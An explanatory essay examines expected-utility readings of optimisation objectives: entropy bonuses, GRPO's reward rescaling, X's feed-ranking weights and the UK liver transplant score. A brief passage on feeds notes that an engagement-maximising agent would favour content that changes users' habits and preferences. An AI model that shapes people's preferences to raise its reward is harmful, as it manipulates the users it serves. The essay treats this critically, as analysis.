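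*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) tries to keep expected utility by limiting where the independence axiom applies. It separates *chance*, where the environment determines the outcome, from *choice*, where the agent does. An agent must accept the outcome of a lottery, but could still do something else when it randomises its own choice. Pitis therefore applies the four axioms only to randomness in the environment, and lets an agent value a choice more highly than a lottery with the same probabilities.

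His theorem concerns an *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability over several actions. The entropy of a policy is −Σ π(y) · ln π(y), and with an even reference over a fixed set of n answers,

KL penalty = β · (ln n − entropy).

The penalty and the bonus then differ only by a constant, so they rank policies identically. In the two-answer example, adding the entropy to the average reward instead of subtracting the KL penalty raises every policy's score by ln 2. The best policy still gives the better answer 73% of the time, and its score is 1.31.

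Pitis adds two kinds of condition on choice. The monotonicity conditions require that better actions get higher probabilities and that improving an option never lowers the value of the choice. The other conditions concern *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The relative chance of two actions must depend only on the difference between their values, whatever else is available, and an action's chance must depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. In the example, having both answers is worth 1.31 and having only the better one is worth 1. Removing the worse answer therefore loses 0.31, so its chance is 1 − e^(−0.31), or 27%. Pitis proves that if there are at least three actions, these conditions imply both the exponential formula for the policy and the entropy bonus.

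The result removes the contradiction, but it depends heavily on the condition linking an action's probability to its value, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. The theorem also assumes that choosing is valuable in itself. This is plausible for a robot that may learn something before it acts, but less so for a chatbot, whose user receives one answer and doesn't benefit from the others the model could have given. For the KL penalty with an uneven reference, Pitis only sketches which axiom would be needed.

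Independence of irrelevant alternatives also fits language poorly. Suppose a model can give 11 answers with equal rewards, and ten of them are paraphrases of each other. The entropy-bonus formula gives the ten paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the one different answer 9%. Pitis suggests grouping similar answers first. Economists developed this remedy for the same problem with nearly identical means of transport.

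Pitis also points out that doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So although raters' choices determine the size of a reward gap, its effect on the policy depends on the β that developers choose.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. A popular method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), dates from 2024 and works with either a checker or a reward model. For each question, the language model writes a group of answers. Every answer's score, its *advantage*, is

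advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Subtracting the average does no harm, because it shifts all the rewards for a question equally. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. Let p be the model's success rate on a question. Without the division, the average update points in the direction that raises p fastest, and its size is proportional to the slope of p. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so for a large group the division multiplies the update by 1/√(p(1 − p)). Since

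d/dp [2 · arcsin(√p)] = 1/√(p(1 − p)),

the training in effect maximises 2 · arcsin(√p), averaged over questions, instead of p. The arcsine is the inverse of the sine function, and here it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

| Success rate p | 0% | 10% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 · arcsin(√p) | 0 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 3.14 |

Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.20. Going from 0% to 10% or from 90% to 100% adds 0.64, about three times as much.

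Several analyses agree on this formula. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives it for large groups and describes the objective as a rescaling of the chance of a correct answer. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves it for the idealised method that knows the true success rate, and notes that a group whose answers are all right or all wrong usually produces no update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the division evens out the noise in the updates but puts extra weight on the easiest and hardest questions.

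The size of the group matters a great deal, however. When the success rate is near 100%, all eight answers in a group of eight will often be correct, so the questions with the largest theoretical weight often produce no update. In the average update with groups of eight, the last step, from 90% to 100%, counts only about 1.3 times as much as the step from 50%. With groups of 16 it counts about 1.7 times as much, and with groups of two the steps count equally.

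### What the rescaled objective values

If a model could reach 100% on every question, both objectives would select it. They differ when it improves on some questions at the expense of others. Suppose one version of a model gets one question right 50% of the time and another question right 100% of the time, while a second version gets each right 85% of the time. The second version has the higher average success rate, 85% against 75%, but the arcsine objective for large groups scores the first slightly higher, at 2.36 on average against 2.35. At low success rates, the objective instead favours equal rates. It ranks 15% on both questions above 0% on one and 50% on the other, although the average is 15% against 25%.

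For a single attempt at a question, 2 · arcsin(√p) isn't an expected utility. If being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0, the expected utility is p, and any other pair of values would also give a straight line in p. The formal reading works only if the outcome is the success rate itself. It is hard to think of a user who would value success rates this way, and the designers of GRPO chose the division to make training stable.

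The division also removes information about the stakes. If a reward model gives two answers 1 and 0 on one question, and 100 and 0 on another, their advantages are the same on both. A question about a lethal dose can therefore carry no more weight in training than one about a film. With groups of two answers, the advantages depend only on which reward is higher. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the reward part of the objective then depends on the margin by which one answer beats the other, which is 60% − 40% = 20% in the Pell Grant example. Even if the raters had reported that the grant was worth 3 to the forty, this would not affect the training.

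Rescaling also interacts with the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the best policy for each round of GRPO from the success rate in the round before. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, an even reference and β = 1, the rescaled gap between the two answers is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50%. The first round's best policy therefore gives the better answer 88% of the time. This widens the gap to 3.1, so the second round's best policy gives that answer 96% of the time, and the third round's 99%. With unscaled rewards, the figure would be 73% in every round. The penalty therefore restrains the model less and less as it improves, even though β stays the same.

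Dr. GRPO, a version that appeared in 2025, removes the curve by leaving out the division. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms that its objective is the mean success rate, which is an ordinary expected utility with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers were still designing methods for both versions in September 2026. Large AI companies seldom publish this much detail about their training, so it is hard to say which version their commercial models use.

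A developer may also have good reason to want an objective that curves with p, the chance that a single attempt is right. *Prompts Live on an Arc* targets *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This suits someone who can run a model several times and check the results. With four attempts, raising p from 0% to 10% increases the chance of success by 34 percentage points, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds only 0.01. If the outcome is the whole batch of attempts, with a utility of 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, pass@k is the expected utility.

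## The weighted score that ranks posts on X

Reward models rely on people's judgements, while the social network X, formerly Twitter, relies mostly on what its users do. Its default feed, "For You", ranks posts by predicting how each user will react to them, for example by liking, replying to or reporting them. Each predicted action adds to or subtracts from a post's score, and the posts with the highest scores appear near the top.

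In August 2026, X published the current weights and the code that runs the feed. Anyone can now calculate how much one action counts relative to another in the score, as Knox and colleagues did for crashes and progress in driving rewards.

### From predicted actions to a score

For each post, a model named Phoenix estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of several dozen actions. The public repository, xAI's *x-algorithm*, describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions:

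score = Σ w(a) · P(a),

where P(a) is the predicted probability of action a and w(a) is its weight. The table shows the main weights from the August release, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them. The figure for viewing time comes from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, and Social Media Today gives matching figures for the most important actions.

| Predicted action | Weight | Value in likes |
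|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 40 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reposting | 1 | 2 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −468 |

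Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying to it. If we ignore the other actions, the post scores 0.10 · 0.5 + 0.01 · 5 = 0.10. A second post has a 10% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.117 = 0.083. The user is three times as likely to reply to the second post, but the 0.05% chance of a report puts it below the first.

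This sum is an expected value, so the formal reading holds at this stage. We can give each possible reaction a number by adding up the weights of the actions in it: 5.5 if the user likes the post and replies, −234 if she only reports it, and 0 if she scrolls past. The score is the average of that number over her possible reactions, with the model's predictions as the probabilities. The actions don't have to be statistically independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

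The weights have changed a good deal. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, a like already had a weight of 0.5, but a reply had 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, written at the time of the release, values a reply at 27 retweets, twice as much as the first source does. The two may describe different versions, since the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that the company had already updated the file once. A report had a weight of about −369, and a reply that the author then engaged with had 75, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. So a report cancelled out about 738 likes in 2023 and 468 in August 2026.

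Some of the weights changed after August. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which covers a release from December 2026, lists a like at 0.708, "not interested" at −55.72 and a report still at −234. Only the ratios matter, so the penalty for a report had fallen to the equivalent of about 331 likes. The penalty for "not interested" had grown relative to a reply but shrunk slightly relative to a like.

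### Why a report weighs so much more than a like

The weights multiply the probability that one viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. After the August release, people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added a note to the code making this distinction, as Antipov explains. A post has a different score for every user, and none of these scores includes a running total of reports, so a post with 468 likes and one report doesn't score 468 · 0.5 − 234 = 0.

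X is right about this, and the distinction matters for organised campaigns. If a thousand people report a post, their reports affect other users mainly through what the model learns, especially about people who behave similarly. The reports do not subtract 234,000 points from the post's score. X also uses a negative reaction for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports could still affect training, moderation and other systems outside the formula.

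However, the formula still trades likes against reports at a rate of 468 to 1 for a single user. A post that she will report with a probability of 1 in 469 and otherwise like scores exactly zero, the same as a post she is certain to scroll past. Anyone whose preferences the score represents would have to be indifferent between showing her the two posts.

The developers justified the large weight by saying that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a small weight would leave reports with no influence. Even with the large weight, reports subtract on average less than half as many points as likes add (468/1,000). But in expected utility theory, rarity doesn't justify a large weight, because the probability already accounts for it. A house fire, for example, isn't bad because it is rare. Engineers who set the weight on pneumonia from its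 frequency in the data made a similar choice. If reports became ten times as common and X cut the weight to match, the formula would treat each report as a tenth as bad as before.

A better defence is that a report is evidence of harm that mostly goes unreported. Suppose upsetting a user is worth −2.34 points and one upset user in 100 files a report. The probability that a post upsets someone is then 100 times the probability of a report, so the right weight on reports is −234. If only one in 200 reported, the right weight would be twice as large. The rarity of reports can therefore justify a larger weight, but only if upset users are about equally likely to report every kind of post, and they may report a crude insult far more readily than a subtle fraud.

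The weight on blocking is also hard to read as a preference. Blocking an author is a stronger step than muting her because it also limits what she can see or do, yet the formula deducts almost twice as much for a mute as for a block.

### Replies with and without a like

The formula gives 5 points to a reply whether or not the user also likes the post. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa stated the condition behind such sums in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text of *multi-attribute utility theory*, which studies outcomes with several aspects. Two aspects satisfy *additive independence* if a person's ranking of lotteries depends only on the probabilities of each aspect separately, and not on how the two go together. For someone who maximises expected utility, this holds exactly when her utility function has the form

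u(x, y) = u₁(x) + u₂(y).

We can test the condition with two posts.

| Post | Half the time | The other half | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user likes it and replies | She does neither | 2.75 |
| B | She likes it without replying | She replies without liking it | 2.75 |

Both posts have a 50% chance of a like and a 50% chance of a reply, so they get the same score. But a reply that comes with a like is probably friendly, and one without a like is more often a complaint. A user who enjoys conversation and dislikes quarrels would prefer post A, and that preference violates additive independence.

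She could still have an expected utility, with an extra term for the combination. Let L be 1 if she likes the post and 0 otherwise, and let R do the same for a reply. The function

u = 0.5L − R + 6LR

gives 0.5 to a like alone, −1 to a reply alone and 5.5 to both. Post A is then worth 2.75 and post B −0.25. To use this function, the model would have to predict the probability of a like and a reply together, which the two separate probabilities don't determine. With 20 possible actions there are about a million combinations, so engineers have a strong practical reason to assume that the values add up.

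They can also treat an important combination as an action of its own, as the 2023 formula did by giving a weight of 75 to a reply that the author engages with. The current formula instead raises the weight on a reply to an original post from 5 to 20 if the user and the author follow each other, as JOPR found in the code. This increases the post's score by a lot only if the user is likely to reply. The sum remains additive because whether the two follow each other is known before scoring.

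The meaning of a reply also depends on why the user writes it. Authors who know the weights can ask for replies or links to their posts, and those replies may be weak evidence of whether anyone valued the post. Mick reports that X labels posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks and, according to its description, does not count predicted replies to them. He couldn't confirm that the rule was active, because the last switch is missing from the public code.

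### Posts scored one at a time

Putting the highest scores first makes sense if each post's value doesn't depend on what else is in the feed. Phoenix builds in this assumption by scoring each candidate independently of the others. This lets X reuse the scores for up to three minutes when someone refreshes the feed, as JOPR points out. But an author's eighth post of the morning gets the same prediction as it would if it were her only one.

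X corrects for this after calculating the sum. It multiplies the score of an author's posts, from the highest-scoring down, by

0.25 + 0.75 · 0.5ᵏ,

where k is the number of her posts that come before. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later ones approach 25%.

Suppose a user follows Anna, who has posts scoring 0.20 and 0.18, and Ben, who has one scoring 0.12. The 62.5% multiplier lowers Anna's second post to 0.1125, below Ben's. Without her first post, the second would keep its 0.18 and rank above his. The order of these two posts therefore depends on a third, so no fixed utility for each post can produce the final order. An expected utility could do so if the outcome were the whole feed, just as F1 depends on the whole table of diagnoses. The 62.5% would then have to be the share of its value that a second post by the same author keeps for the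 reader, although X applies the same figure to a close friend and to a newspaper reporting on two different wars.

A later step makes neighbouring posts less alike, which sacrifices some score. X also multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which gives zero a meaning it doesn't have in utility theory. A post from an unfollowed account with a score of 0.20 falls to 0.15 and still ranks above a followed account's post at 0.14. If every post had started with 0.10 more points, the first would have 0.225 and the second 0.24, reversing their order. Adding a constant to every utility should never change a ranking, so the discount makes sense only if scrolling past, which scores zero, is a neutral result.

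Multiplication would also raise a negative score, since 0.75 · (−0.10) = −0.075. X avoids this by first squeezing negative scores into a narrow band just above zero. This keeps bad posts in order but removes most of the difference in score between a post that might annoy someone and one she would very probably report.

### What people click on and what they want to see

X chooses which posts to show a user, so her reply to one shows only that she preferred answering it to scrolling on. A woman who corrects a false rumour about herself, for example, may well wish that the rumour had never appeared. This is a problem for a common defence of engagement ranking, which is that people's choices show what they want better than surveys do.

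In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues ran an experiment with about 800 Twitter users to test how far engagement and stated preferences differ. For each participant, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, including what emotions it expressed, how they felt after reading it, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

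In the engagement feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the engagement feed's political tweets and 38% of the chronological feed's. Participants slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, but not its political tweets. So engagement partly indicates what people want, but it is a less reliable guide for political tweets.

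Milli and colleagues also ranked the collected tweets by the participants' own answers. The resulting feed had less anger and hostility, partly because it showed less material from the other political side. That reduction might strengthen echo chambers, so asking people what they want doesn't guarantee a feed that is good for public debate.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a more recent study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues compared posts with the general values of 715 X users. The users answered a questionnaire covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and the researchers scored the posts in each user's "For You" feed and "Following" feed, which contains only accounts the user follows. The ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

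Replies seem to explain much of this. According to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?*, they made up only 6.8% of interactions but strongly influenced what people saw next, and users often replied to posts they disagreed with. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but the researchers could not establish why. They only observed the feeds, in September and October 2024, so the study can't isolate the effect of any single weight.

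X had changed its formula by the time the study appeared. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait". He said that X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large rather than 15 times. Engadget cites no independent measurement of the fall in ragebait.

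Viewing time is an even weaker sign of benefit than a reply. The 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed its apparent absence from Twitter's formula, because people can't help staring at some things they would never share. The August 2026 formula gives viewing time a low weight, so 125 seconds of it count as much as a like that is certain to happen. In October, Elon Musk announced a model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and another that finds posts they will read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that an outrageous claim can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can, and that X hasn't disclosed how much influence the new models have.

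### The user, the company and the public

The probabilities in the score are predicted for each user, but the weights are the same for everyone, apart from exceptions such as the one for friends. If the score were each user's utility function, everyone would have to value a reply as much as ten likes, including people who never want to argue online. This is a stronger assumption than pooling raters in a reward model, because nobody asked the users what they value.

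*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system in which users set their own weights on values and a model detects those values in posts. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. A user's own weights more plausibly represent her preferences than weights chosen for her, but they still apply to the values a post expresses rather than to how reading it affects her.

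Some of the weights fit the company's interests more easily. A copied link can bring outsiders to X, which may help explain why it counts as much as 40 likes, though JOPR also mentions its rarity and the effort it takes. When Musk announced the October changes, he shared a chart of the total seconds people actively spend on X. More time leaves more room for advertisements, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* observes, but the announcement doesn't establish that this was the motive. If the aim is advertising revenue, the score is at most a rough proxy for it, because it has no term for what an advertiser pays. X handles advertisements after ranking and can move posts to put an advertisement next to suitable ones.

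A company may also accept less engagement now to keep its users for years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert report on recommender systems, warns that maximising predicted engagement can put clicks and likes ahead of stronger signals of long-term value to users. If the company aimed to keep users for years, its interests would overlap more with theirs, but it would have to base the weights on evidence about how people fare over months rather than on how often they tap a button.

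The score is least plausible as a measure of the public's utility. A false rumour that readers enjoy and pass on gains points for every predicted share, while the harm to its victim counts only if readers are likely to report it or react badly. X limits some of this harm with separate rules that hide or remove posts. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X left the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules out of the release, so that spammers couldn't study them.

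Defending the score as a compromise between users, the company and the public, as in Harsanyi's theorem, would require a utility function for each party and a decision about how much each should count. A single weight of 5 on replies combines all of these judgements, and nobody can recover them from it.

### Feeds that change what people want

Expected utility theory takes a person's preferences as given and ranks her options by them. A feed can change those preferences, because what people read affects what they care about and how they behave. When it does, the theory doesn't settle which preferences should determine the ranking.

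Suppose a user enjoys gardening posts, which score an average of 0.10 for her, while political quarrels score 0.06. After a month of quarrels she would get into the habit of replying, and their average score would rise to 0.20. Over a year, a feed of quarrels would average (0.06 + 11 · 0.20)/12, or about 0.19 per post, almost twice as much as gardening. She prefers the gardening feed now, but after a year of quarrels she might sincerely say she prefers the quarrels.

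At the start, X's formula would rank the quarrels lower, because it adds up only the reactions to the post being scored, and 0.06 is less than 0.10. An agent that maximised engagement over a whole year would choose them, because its return includes the later gains from changing her habits. A company could produce the same result without such an agent. If its engineers tried many sets of weights and kept whichever raised active time over several months, they would tend to select weights that make people more habitual users, even if nobody intended this.

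A feedback loop can also arise without any change in what the user values. If she replies angrily to a few posts, the model raises its estimate of how often she will reply to similar ones, and the feed shows her more of them. Epstein describes such a loop, but his study compared posts with the values people reported, so it doesn't show that the feed changed those values. Participants in Milli's experiment did say the political tweets in the engagement feed made them feel worse about the other side, but a feeling just after reading may not last.

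Stated preferences can change too, so ranking by them doesn't remove the problem. Ranking only by the preferences a person had when she joined would protect her from manipulation, but it would ignore a taste for jazz that she later acquired and is glad to have. Ranking only by her latest preferences would reward whatever had changed them. Treating her earlier and later selves as two people and adding up their utilities requires a weight for each, and the axioms don't specify those weights.

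In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define the right objective for an AI system that can influence people's preferences. They found that each either let the system influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious. For a feed, the most cautious rule might forbid showing anything that could change a reader's mind, which would exclude most good journalism.

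## A liver transplant score and the judgements in a single number

In the UK, a single number also helps determine who gets a liver transplant. There are too few donated livers for everyone who needs one. Since March 2018, the public body NHS Blood and Transplant has ranked most adults on the waiting list by a *Transplant Benefit Score*. The score is how long a patient is likely to live with the liver on offer, minus how long she is likely to live without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the offer.

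### Two predictions and a subtraction

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into the score. They include both people's ages, the patient's disease and blood tests, and the size and number of any tumours. One statistical model uses such facts to predict survival on the waiting list, and another predicts survival after a transplant.

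Statisticians fit these models to the records of past patients. Each has a baseline curve S₀(t), the share of reference patients still alive after time t, and an estimate b of how much each fact x raises or lowers the death rate. In the standard model of this kind, a patient's own curve is

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

If 80% of reference patients survive a year and a patient's facts double the death rate, her chance of surviving the year is 0.8² = 64%. The area under her curve is the time she can expect to live. The score counts only the first five years, so it is

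score = (area under the curve with a transplant) − (area under the curve without one), both from year 0 to year 5.

The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains the score to patients as the difference in their chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant, which would be a different utility function. If a patient would die next week without a transplant and live for four years with one, the transplant adds four years of life but doesn't change their chance of being alive in five years.

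Before choosing this score, NHS Blood and Transplant compared it with two other rules, offering livers by need (the shortest survival without a transplant) or by what it called utility (the longest survival with one). Three invented patients show how the rules differ.

| Patient | Expected years without a transplant | Expected years with one | Gain | Who would choose this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
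| Xenia | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | Someone ranking by need |
| Yusuf | 1.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | Someone ranking by benefit |
| Zoe | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 | Someone ranking by survival afterwards |

*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life overall.

The formal reading holds here, because giving the liver to the patient with the highest score maximises the total time that everyone on the list can expect to live over the next five years. If W is that total when nobody gets the liver, giving it to a patient changes the total to W plus her score. The calculation assumes that a patient who misses this liver will never get another. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that between 59% and 74% of the adults who joined the list each year had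 a transplant within a year. The loss from passing someone over is therefore often smaller than her score, especially if she can safely wait a few months.

### A horizon of five years

Suppose Aisha is 30 and Brian is 65, and each has a constant death rate. Without a transplant, the rate is 0.25 a year for Aisha and 0.5 for Brian. A transplant lowers it to 0.02 for Aisha and 0.06 for Brian. At a death rate of r, a patient's expected time alive within the next H years is (1 − e^(−rH))/r.

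| Years counted | Aisha without | Aisha with | Aisha's gain | Brian without | Brian with | Brian's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 11.6 | 9.6 |

Brian gets the liver if we count survival over the next five years, and Aisha gets it if we count 11 years or more. With a transplant, both would be expected to live for most of the first five years, so the five-year ranking depends mainly on how soon each would die without one. It excludes most of what Aisha would gain, because that comes later.

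The preference reading fails for the same reason. A patient whose utility function counted only the first five years after the operation would be indifferent between dying at the end of them and living another forty years.

### The complaints about age and cancer

Seven patient organisations made this objection in April 2025 in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They explain that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data, and that this choice underestimates the benefit for younger people. They also quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, which found that the score favours older patients by predicting that benefit rises with age. The score predicted more benefit for older patients too well to qualify for the waiting list than for many younger patients with a UKELD score above 60, which the study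 classes as highly urgent. UKELD is a British measure of liver disease severity.

The website agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. According to the site, NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it makes difficult choices to save as many lives as possible.

The organisation has some evidence for this. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and survival after transplants did not get worse. The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years. More livers also went to older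 patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates became more equal across ages. So younger patients can be right that they wait longer even if fewer people died, at least at first, as NHS Blood and Transplant says.

The complaint about liver cancer comes from a different source, a letter by Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) titled *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, which questioned the score's results and called for more transparency. The patient organisations cite this letter when they describe an "unintended consequence" for people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer. They say the scheme's monitors had the algorithm adjusted, and they asked whether the change had worked. Liver cancer's share of new adult registrations on the waiting list fell from 20% in the year before the scheme to 17% in 2024/25, but registrations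 don't show who received a transplant.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models' estimates in October 2022. A formal review then proposed larger changes. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from September 2025, the review's draft recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life, an end to counting age as an unadjusted factor, and a way for patients to appeal. The charity complained that adjustments agreed earlier had not been implemented for over five years. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still uses the Transplant Benefit Score, and late that year NHS Blood and Transplant was evaluating changes from the review.

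### Errors of prediction and choices of value

We can separate these complaints by imagining that doctors knew exactly how long each patient would live with and without a transplant. If a model predicted that a tumour would lengthen a patient's life, that knowledge would expose the mistake. But it wouldn't settle the case of Aisha and Brian, because their death rates are the same in every row of the table and only the number of years counted changes.

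Some of the scheme's revisions clearly concern prediction. NHS Blood and Transplant's paper on updating the models, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, describes a decision to base them on patients who registered between 2013 and 2016 instead of in the earliest registration year. If survival has changed over time, every prediction made from the older baseline is out of date.

Other revisions are harder to classify. In May 2023, after discussions in two committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero, although it was statistically significant in the models for patients without cancer. A committee might do this because it distrusts the estimate, which is a judgement about prediction. Or it might think that being in hospital shouldn't affect a patient's priority, however well it predicts death. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*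 considers a similar choice. Predictions of patients' behaviour could increase the total benefit from scarce livers, but greater accuracy alone wouldn't make using those predictions fair.

Both kinds of reason also apply to the five-year limit. Predictions about year 15 are less reliable than predictions about year three, so a longer horizon would add error. But leaving out the later years amounts to predicting that they are worth nothing, which is almost certainly a larger error for a 30-year-old.

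### What the number settles

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that turning a real problem into an objective, a set of options and a list of constraints requires value judgements. They identify six problems that people may neglect, including leaving values out and treating the "optimal" answer as a justification in itself. The liver score has several of these problems.

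The score's designers had to choose what counts as an outcome, and they chose time alive. One patient in the joint statement waited over three years and by the second year could do nothing but nap on the sofa. The score counts those years the same as healthy ones. PSC Support agrees with the review that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting. But leaving quality of life out gives it a weight of zero, which is probably further from anyone's view of its importance than a rough estimate would be.

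They also had to choose whose outcomes count. The score counts patients on the list but not their children, their carers or people whose doctors never referred them. It gives each patient's years the same weight, which is one way to compare different people's utilities. The axioms do not determine how to make that comparison.

Within the five-year limit, the score counts two extra years for certain the same as an even chance of four extra years or none, though a cautious patient might much prefer the certain two. It also counts four extra years for one person the same as one extra year for each of four people. Like X's formula, the score is additive, so it has no term for how evenly the years are shared.

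Laufer and colleagues add that someone has to decide which choices the optimisation covers. The score applies only to livers from donors who died of brain injury, about half of the total. Livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some people who do badly under the national score. Changing the score would therefore affect whom doctors choose for the other livers, and an evaluation of the national scheme alone would miss this. Surgeons can also decline an offer, and one patient had 34 offers. Offers to named patients based on the score led to roughly a third of the UK's liver transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

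Finally, ranking patients by a single number assumes that every pair of claims can be compared. NHS Blood and Transplant calculates the score to five decimal places. If the unit is days, a difference of one in the fifth place is less than one second of predicted life, and it would still determine who gets the offer. The patient's registration number breaks the tie only if the scores are identical.

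### Judging a choice by what would otherwise have happened

The score compares a patient's survival with the liver to her survival without it, although only one of these will happen. This is compatible with expected utility because the score subtracts one average from another. A doctor who believes in "first, do no harm" may want a different score, one that treats causing a death by operating as worse than failing to prevent one.

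Suppose 100 patients could have an operation, and 50 would survive the year without it and 80 with it. These figures fit two very different situations.

| Situation | Saved by the operation | Killed by it | Survive either way | Die either way | Extra survivors | Score if a death caused counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operation harms nobody | 30 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 − 3 · 0 = 30 |
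| The operation harms some | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 50 − 3 · 20 = −10 |

Someone who judges the operation by the number of survivors should recommend it in both situations, while the cautious doctor should recommend it only in the first. But she can't tell from survival records which situation she is in, because each patient's outcome is recorded either with the operation or without it, never both.

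Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, study rules like hers. They call a utility *counterfactual* if it depends on what would have happened under the other options as well as on what did happen. Critics argue that such utilities are incoherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil gave the example of a forced choice between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and the other with a 1/7 chance. Suppose the riskier game earns 1 point whenever the player survives it but would have died in the other, and the safer game earns only half a point in the reverse case. If the two games are independent, the expected scores are

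riskier game: 5/6 · 1/7 = 5/42, and safer game: ½ · 1/6 · 6/7 = 3/42.

The rule recommends the riskier game, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers make more sense for a judge choosing whether to release an arrested person or demand cash bail. Suppose 5/6 of people would avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 would under bail. Bail then prevents a rearrest for about 14% of people but causes one for about 12% who would otherwise have avoided it. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes.

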